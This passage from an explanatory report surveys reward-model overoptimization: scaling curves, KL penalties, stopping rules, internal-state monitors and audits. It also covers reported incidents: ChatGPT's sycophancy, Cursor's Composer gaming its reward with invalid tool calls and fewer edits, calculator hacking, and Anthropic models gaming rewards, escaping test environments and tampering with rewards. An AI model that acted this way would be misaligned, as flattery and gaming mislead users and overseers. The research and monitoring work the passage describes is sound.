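To measure how hard they had pushed, the researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on the number of answers (log is the natural logarithm):

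KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Two simple curves described the gain in true quality, R, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how strongly that rise reverses. With both methods, β was smaller for larger reward models, so they withstood more optimization before quality fell.

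Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and the reward model's own score equals d. The reward model's actual scores rose less regularly, but they kept rising.

| d | KL | Answers to choose from (n) | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

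True quality peaks at d = 2. By d = 4 the score has doubled again, but the highest-scoring of 24 million answers is no better than the first answer the model would have written.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and it correctly predicted results they had not seen when they chose it.

With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at about d = 20 and returns to zero at about d = 55. These distances are only illustrative, because in practice each method has its own α and β. In the experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both in improving answers and in making them worse, so a distance that is safe for one method may be far too long or too short for the other.

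### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgments instead of a gold model's, and the curve found for reinforcement learning still fit well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias reused the gold model design to measure how much it helps to have more labeled data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true quality they could reach by best-of-n sampling.

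That peak rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, while straight-line growth explained 57.1 percent. Growth with log M itself fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peak rises slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent.

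Aouad and colleagues also derived how far developers should optimize against a reward model. In their theory, the useful amount of KL divergence grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A limit that suits a reward model trained on many comparisons would therefore be too loose for one trained on few. They have not yet tested this with human labels or with reinforcement learning.

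### Why quality falls while the score rises

Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and some unrelated noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. If an answer scores two points above the mean, then on average one of those points comes from quality and the other from noise. Answers with higher scores are therefore still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

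Gao and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons the reward model learned from. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model will score length highly, and training will keep lengthening answers after the extra words have stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), adds that a single score can't capture everything people care about. A valid proof and an invented argument may get the same score, and training will favor the invented one if it is easier to produce.

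Developers usually watch the training loss and the reward model's average score. In the table, the score rises by one point between d = 1 and d = 2, while answers improve, and by another point between d = 2 and d = 3, while they get worse. KL divergence also rises through both stages. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons won't reveal the decline either if those comparisons contain only answers from before training.

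Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that careful human evaluation, which would reveal the problem, does not run alongside training. The decline can therefore go unseen until someone reviews the finished model. Bajaj also describes a programming error in TRL, a widely used training library, that corrupted model updates while the loss fell as usual. A contributor discovered the error when comparing the code with another developer's published specification.

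### Stopping a run when an outside score falls

A developer can periodically test the language model on something other than the reward model, such as a benchmark or a comparison by separate judges. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests in an automatic stopping rule for computing services that train many models at once. If the test score falls twice in a row, the software ends the run, keeps the best saved version of the model and frees the processors for another job.

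The researchers tested the rule on simulated training curves, not real training runs. Each trial had 200 jobs, 80 percent of which represented reinforcement learning with a reward model. In 60 percent of those, quality peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then declined. In the other 40 percent, it rose to the end. The rule received noisy outside scores but not the labels marking which jobs would fail.

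| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Other runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the outside score (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 65 percent of planned training completed | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Of the runs that EvalStop ended, 98.3 percent were failing. The training loss was a poor indicator of failure because it leveled off at about the same point in good and bad runs.

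EvalStop saved more computing when the outside test was more frequent. In the main trials, with a test after every 15 percent of the run, it saved 9.9 percent of the planned computing. It saved 24.1 percent with tests after every 5 percent of the run, and less than 1 percent with tests after every 30. At the 15 percent interval, if quality peaked at 60 percent of the run, the first lower score would come at 75 percent and the second at 90, leaving only a tenth of the run to save. A late stop wastes computing but does not harm the result, because the software has kept the best version.

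At the highest noise level the researchers tried, EvalStop missed about 30 percent of failing runs and wrongly stopped 14 percent of the others.

These figures don't measure how well the rule would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues modeled the failing runs on the 2022 results, so the rise and fall that EvalStop looks for is built into the simulation. A real run might dip for a while and then recover. They call a replay of real training records "the primary missing validation".

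The simulation also treats the outside score as true quality plus random error. A real benchmark can fail more systematically, as SWE-bench Verified did when models had already seen its problems. The outside score could then keep rising while the answers got worse, and EvalStop would not stop the run.

### Signals inside the models

Language models and reward models turn text into long lists of numbers, called internal states, before they produce a word or a score. Several groups have searched these states for signs of gaming, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking.

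*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reinforcement learning kept reinforcing the apologies, and the run eventually collapsed.

To test whether gamed and normal answers produce different internal states in a language model, researchers took 100 requests and, for each one, picked out by hand eight gamed and eight normal answers from training. They compared the internal states using a measure that equals 1 when two states point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among gamed answers, 0.75 among normal ones, and only 0.45 between the two groups.

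These averages come from real answers, and the gap between them is large. To turn them into an alarm, developers would still need to know how many gamed answers a given cutoff catches and how many normal ones it flags. The researchers also knew which answers were gamed before they compared them.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, came closer to a way to detect reward model failure, using real training runs on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into a compact internal description, and trained it to keep information that helps predict people's preferences and discard the rest.

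The researchers mapped where the language model's answers fell in this space before reinforcement learning. After training, normal answers fell in the same region, but answers that gamed the reward model fell far outside it. The pattern held for all four models on 15 sets of requests. It did not appear in standard reward models, so developers would have to train a special one to use this check.

The alarm flags an answer if it lies so far out that fewer than 1 in 100 original answers should be there. The share of flagged answers indicates how bad the gaming has become. Even with a healthy model, the alarm should flag about 1 percent of answers, so developers would watch for a rise above that level.

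Because the training runs were real, they give stronger evidence than a simulation would that gaming can leave a detectable trace. But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as gamed, using a list of common patterns. If it missed a new kind of gaming, the researchers could not tell whether their method would catch it. The method might also flag a better kind of answer as an outlier if the original model never wrote answers like it.

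*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes searching for a reward model's weaknesses before the main training. One model searches for answers that exploit a fixed reward model, while a second learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal states. During the main training, the second model lowers the reward for suspicious answers. The protection depends on whether the search found the weaknesses that the main training later exploits.

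Developers can also look for gaming after training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tracked the internal states of models that had already learned to game their rewards as they wrote answers. Signs of gaming often appeared early in an answer and persisted, so a monitor might catch some gaming before the answer is complete.

### What a limit on KL divergence can do

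Developers' usual safeguard is to make distance from the starting model costly. They subtract a penalty from the reward model's score during training:

training reward = score − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular safeguard of its kind, used in most such training as of 2026.

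In the 2022 experiment, the penalty did not raise the highest quality that training could reach. True quality at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, and someone still had to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty made the results worse when the reward model was designed to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers.

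The real runs by Miao and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the task. GPT-4 compared answers from a Llama 2 model trained with InfoRM and no penalty against answers from versions trained with a standard reward model. On requests that tested harmlessness, the InfoRM version won 63.6 percent of comparisons and lost 7.6 percent against the standard version without a penalty. Against the standard version with a penalty, it won only 34.9 percent and lost 28.4 percent. The penalty evidently removed most of the standard version's disadvantage.

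On requests that tested helpfulness, the penalty seems to have made the standard version worse. The InfoRM version's wins rose from 58.5 to 64.4 percent and its losses fell from 13.9 to 9.9 percent. The penalty improved harmlessness in all four language models, but it improved helpfulness in only two and reduced it in the other two.

*ARMOR* (2026) tested whether a penalty could rescue a run in which overoptimization had already begun. Its experiments resumed training with penalties of several strengths, but none made training both stable and productive. The strongest penalized good and bad changes about equally.

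ARMOR's explanation is that the penalty discourages answers the starting model would rarely have written but does little to stop training from eliminating good ones. If the starting model used two styles equally often and the trained model uses only one, the KL divergence is just log 2, or about 0.7, however valuable the lost style was.

A reward model's average score can rise enormously even when the KL divergence is tiny. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that this can happen when the scores are heavy-tailed, with a few rare answers getting extreme scores. Suppose the starting model writes a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model gives that answer 10,000 points and everything else zero. If training raises the answer's frequency to 1 in 100, the average score goes from 0.01 to 100. The KL divergence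 is only about 0.08, a fiftieth of the distance at which quality peaked in the table. This is a mathematical possibility that matters in practice only for reward models with such extreme scores.

A large KL divergence doesn't prove failure either. Huang and colleagues used the language model's internal states to keep updating their reward model during training. Language models trained on it moved further from their starting point than those trained on a fixed reward model, but they also gave better answers. On one benchmark that adjusts for length, a Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 28.4 to 34.5 percent.

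*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward model can do without correcting the model. The paper notes that some recent training has succeeded without a KL penalty. However, one of its examples used rule-based rewards, such as those from software that checks a final answer, so its success provides little evidence about learned reward models.

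Fresh labels can correct the reward model itself. Gao and colleagues calculated how much it would help to pause a run several times and train a new reward model on the language model's latest answers. If each new reward model is as good as the first, k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final quality. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 20 from about 5 to about 12. They did not test this prediction.

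### What the experiments leave out

Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold model. They can ask people to judge a sample of answers, but they have no perfect score at every step of training to show exactly where quality began to fall.

People's judgments can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A person watching would have approved, so predicting that approval more accurately would not have helped. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not include such errors of human judgment because it defined the gold model's score as correct.

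The language models in the 2022 experiment were also too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Current systems are far more capable, so the curves are more useful for understanding how overoptimization happens than for predicting where a new model's quality will peak.

The gold models' scoring also stayed fixed, so these experiments cover only drift caused by training, not drift caused by changes in what people want. If users came to prefer shorter answers, a model's KL divergence would not change, and its answers would still fall inside the region that Miao and colleagues mapped. EvalStop would also fail to detect the decline if its benchmark still rewarded the old kind of answer. Developers need new judgments from current users to detect this drift.

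## Reward failures found in AI models already in use

Developers have no gold model to show that a released system has got worse, but users can tell them. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faulty rewards that affected ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people, and from November 2025 it mentioned goblins more and more often.

### The thumbs-up reward

In early 2025, the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for these updates combined separately weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

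The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 8.

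| Weight on the thumbs signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 6.00 |

Once the thumbs signal has more than 40 percent of the weight, training favors flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher. Two changes that each moved 25 percent of the weight to the thumbs signal would look safe when tested separately, but together they would make training favor flattery. OpenAI suspected something similar had happened with its update, which also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

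### Good test results and an uneasy team

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI decided which version of ChatGPT to launch. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

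HH also did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing: thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. Users who enjoyed flattery would raise the test result for the same reason that earlier users had raised the reward.

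OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these checks, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a more specific warning before the launch. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

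OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining right away. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

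OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, and that Altman expected to finish the change for paying users later that day.

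The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the blame on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On May 2 it published the fuller account and announced changes to its launch process:

- tests for sycophancy before each launch
- a rule that problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B results look good
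- an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback
- public notice of small updates, including their known limitations

The rule about blocking launches most directly addresses what went wrong, because OpenAI had the testers' warning in April but gave more weight to the A/B results. The rule still works only if managers are willing to delay a popular version when a few colleagues dislike it.

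### The flattery that remained

OpenAI restored a version from late March that employees called GG. This version was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, although OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior". Altman had also written that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GG remained the default until August, when GPT-5, a less flattering model, replaced GPT-4o.

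The most flattering version lasted about five days, but a milder form of the fault lasted at least four months. During 2025, Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain all the cases, because some of the troubling conversations had begun in March. Nor can we tell from a list of cases how many crises would have happened anyway. But the cases do show why restoring an older version did not establish that ChatGPT was safe.

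OpenAI still had a reason to prefer an agreeable chatbot. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back to it daily.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

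OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault that was harder to find, ChatGPT's increasing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked the company to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

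A word can still be very rare after its use rises by 175 percent. If 4 answers in a million had mentioned goblins before, 11 in a million would afterwards. The company saw little cause for alarm and did not find the source.

The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and both users and employees noticed. This time OpenAI looked at which personality users had chosen for the chatbot. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". All the other responses, 97.5 percent of the total, produced the remaining 33.3 percent. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives a relative rate, and the ratio of the two rates is:

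(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.3415 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as all others. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the difference didn't yet prove that a reward was at fault, because instructions to be playful might have produced the goblins on their own.

The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing one of those words.

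Comparing answers to the same task matters because a request for a fairy tale might lead to both goblins and high scores. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, which the reward was supposed to favor. Replacing only the goblin and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score. Either way, the reward made goblins more common during training.

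### From one personality to the rest

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers written without them. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over from the Nerdy training.

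Reused training data could then pass the habit on to later models. Developers often train a model to imitate a collection of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Earlier models write some of those answers, so a rewarded answer that mentioned goblins could enter the collection and make the next model more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the collection used for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without these answers, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

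OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction telling the model to avoid them unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction, which appeared twice, came to light when OpenAI published Codex's code. OpenAI published its explanation later that week, on April 29. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it, and OpenAI included a command to restore the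 goblins in Codex.

Dropping a reward changes a language model's behavior more slowly than dropping a target changes people's. Schedulers at the veterans' hospitals had less reason to enter false dates as soon as the hospitals dropped their 14-day goal. A language model keeps the habits it has acquired, and another model trained on its answers can pick them up without ever receiving the reward.

### Why one fix took days and the other months

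OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH before its release, but the company acted only after users complained. User complaints about overfamiliarity also prompted the search that found the goblins, though a researcher had to suggest which words to look for. Routine measurements gave no clear warning in either case. OpenAI notes that the goblins did not show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training metric.

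HH was in use for about five days, while the goblin habit lasted more than five months. OpenAI could withdraw HH quickly because it had an earlier version ready and didn't need to know what was wrong with the new one. Staff met on Monday to work out the cause, after OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. The goblin habit had grown over several models, so there was no single bad update to reverse. Going back to a model from before November would have meant giving up months of other improvements.

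The company also had less reason to hurry with the goblins. A single goblin does no harm, and some users found them charming, whereas flattery can encourage someone to act on a dangerous idea. The goblins took longer to fix partly because OpenAI was trying to remove their cause. Restoring GG ended an embarrassing week but only reduced the flattery, and OpenAI needed a new model to reduce it further.

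### A coding assistant trained on its users

Cursor, which makes programming software, has described two reward failures in its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

Cursor's AI model Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

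Part of the reward also depended on the changes Composer made to a user's code. Composer could get a bad score for a risky change but not for asking what the user wanted, so it asked more questions and edited less. Cursor was monitoring the share of responses that included edits, saw it fall sharply, and changed the reward. A single conversation would not have revealed the fault, because some questions are useful.

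Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because people with work to do will object when the assistant stops helping. That is plausible for code, because users can tell whether it runs. Live users offer less protection against flattery, because the users who enjoyed GPT-4o's praise also supplied the reward.

### A fault that OpenAI could detect but not forecast

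Another failure in ChatGPT appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as reward hacking.

Researchers studied a way to catch reward failures before a model's release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for misbehavior. OpenAI tried a version of this check before releasing GPT-5.4. When the researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 after its release, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the fault before users encountered it.

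The method was much worse at predicting how common the fault would become. Calculator hacking occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. They had fixed the forecast before looking at the results, and they attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real service. Most of their other forecasts were closer.

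### Warnings that Anthropic caught and missed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, tended to game its rewards and that the company did not detect this until late in training. Anthropic has since built tools to look for such behavior during training. In February 2026, these tools helped the company discover that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model not yet released, was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and was addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

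By that spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. It also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. At OpenAI a year earlier, managers had trusted the numbers over people's warnings. Using both human and automated checks helps only if someone investigates when they disagree.

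To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that other models had gamed or that reviewers had found easy to game. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. None of Anthropic's released models that went through the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. The experiment suggests that gaming a reward can lead to much worse behavior than a verbal tic, but the result isn't typical, because the experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed tasks than normal training would.

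### How common these failures are

The two cases OpenAI chose to report don't show how often rewards fail. Cursor and Anthropic have reported failures too, but these are also self-reported, and nobody has published a list of all the rewards developers use and how many went wrong. Anthropic's figure of more than 10 percent doesn't measure this either, because it includes broken and misconfigured tasks and refers to training rather than to faults in released models.

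The known cases are also skewed toward faults that are easy to see. "Goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. A reward that made answers slightly too confident might do more harm without producing anything so easy to detect. Definitions also affect which faults are included. Williams and colleagues write that calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 models, so they evidently did not put the goblins in that category.

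Companies' accounts of their own failures also vary in quality. The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o withdrawal "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). The second explanation still left out the fact that the version OpenAI had restored was also sycophantic, which Altman acknowledged elsewhere and journalists later described in detail.

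In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing such problems, with six reports covering the previous six months. Regular reports will make more cases public. To estimate how common the failures are, outsiders would also need to know how many models and rewards each developer examined, how it searched them, and how many searches found nothing.

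## Applying these checks to reward models in training

AI companies have described reward failures that they often noticed only after users complained. Most of the checks that exposed bad metrics in hospitals, police forces and armies have a counterpart that developers could use earlier, during training.

| Evidence about an organization | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Insider testimony | Reports from testers and staff |
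| Threshold effects | Scores that cluster at a grader's pass mark |
| Outside counts | Fresh judgments that play no part in the reward |
| Audits | Samples of answers that careful judges grade again |
| Natural experiments | Training runs that differ in one reward |

### Testers, staff and the model's own account

Developers already use people's impressions, as in OpenAI's vibe checks and its employees' reports of goblins. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check at Meta. The company trained a reward model to predict whether users would mark a chatbot's reply with a heart, then used it to train new versions of the chatbot. Staff who read the replies noticed a more cheerful tone. One version also kept ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

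Reading replies by hand is slow and misses small changes. In a milder version, 2.0 percent of replies contained "bye", up from 0.72 percent, and the researchers saw no gaming. Someone who read 50 of its replies would expect to find only one "bye", too few to suggest a problem.

Retired New York police officers could explain how a colleague had turned a burglary into a lesser offense. An AI tester sees only the finished answer, and if the tester questions the model, its account may be unreliable. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in which they were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic first reported that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, but later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. One model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

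### Scores that cluster at a pass mark

The four-hour A&E target produced a cluster because it set a threshold between success and failure. An ordinary reward model gives a continuous score with no such threshold. But developers often grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for each request. A second AI model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria carry 3, 2 and 1 points and the grader accepts the first two, the reward is 5/6, or about 0.83.

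Each criterion is therefore a small target. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 53,447 cases in which a grader marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In about a third of them, the criterion had two requirements and the grader accepted a response that met only one.

To look for a threshold effect, a developer would need a finer measure than whether an answer met the criterion, such as the grader's estimate of how likely the answer is to meet it. If the grader accepts anything above 50 percent, an unusually large number of answers scoring between 50 and 55 percent would suggest that the model has learned to do just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking the distribution of scores, disagreements among graders, and high scores with little independent support, but no developer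 seems to have published a search for clusters at a pass mark.

Searching for clusters of scores near a threshold would miss gaming that pushes scores well past it. If training makes a fabricated argument so convincing that the grader is 99 percent sure of it, no cluster forms near the threshold. A cluster would not prove harm either, since the cluster of hospital waiting times at four hours was associated with fewer deaths.

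### Fresh judgments from outside the reward

An independent check on a reward model during training requires judges that do not contribute to the reward. Researchers often use a stronger AI model as the judge because people cannot grade answers at every stage.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap grader's scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, that grader and a stronger one from another company, which cost 20 times as much, scored answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, both scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's kept rising to 72 percent. In the main science run, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

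Constant harshness would lower a grader's scores throughout, but it would not make them fall while the other grader's scores rose. The widening gap between England's crime survey and its police figures supported the same kind of inference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger grader's errors could also change as the model's writing changes.

An outside grader that uses the same rubric misses whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong graders who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those who judged without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly, a perfect outside count of waits for first eye appointments would have missed the patients who lost their sight while waiting for follow-ups.

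Companies also get fresh human judgments by testing models on live users, but these are not independent if the reward came from earlier users' reactions, as it did with GPT-4o. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart score correlated at 0.95 with how often users left hearts, and Han and colleagues suggest using the score alongside other checks to block releases. But Meta had not trained those versions directly on the heart score, and by Goodhart's law the correlation might not hold if it did.

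Checking a reward against an outside count is much easier when questions have known answers, which requests for advice or essays do not. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check 25,600 answers that a small model wrote during training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so training had not inflated the reward.

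### Grading a sample again

In an audit, more careful judges rescore a random sample of answers that a grader has already scored. Mahmoud and colleagues did this when choosing a grader, comparing each candidate's judgments of answers to 1,000 medical requests with the majority vote of their three-model panel. GPT-5 wrongly accepted a criterion in 4.4 percent of its judgments, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3 percent, and the worst candidate in 37.1 percent.

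Reward models need to be audited again during training, because training changes the answers they grade. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the researchers reviewed the criteria it had newly accepted since the previous check. The whole panel rejected 39 percent of them early in the medical run and 65 percent later. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Suppose a developer knows that its grader normally gets 3 percent of answers wrong. Auditors draw 400 answers at random and find that the grader misgraded 24 of them, or 6 percent, when they expected 12. If the true rate is still 3 percent, the standard error, which measures how much the sample's rate typically varies by chance, is:

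√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points

The result is 3 points above normal, or about 3.5 standard errors. Chance would produce 24 or more errors in only about one sample in 800, so something has probably changed. The auditors would have to read the misgraded answers to find out whether the model has learned to fool the grader or users have brought harder requests.

The same audit could easily miss a rare fault. If a fault is present in 0.5 percent of answers, the probability that a sample of 400 contains none of them is:

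0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A fault that occurs in 0.5 percent of answers would be absent from a random sample of 400 answers 13 percent of the time. On average, the sample would contain two faulty answers, too few to stand out. But a service that gives 100 million answers a day would give 500,000 faulty ones.

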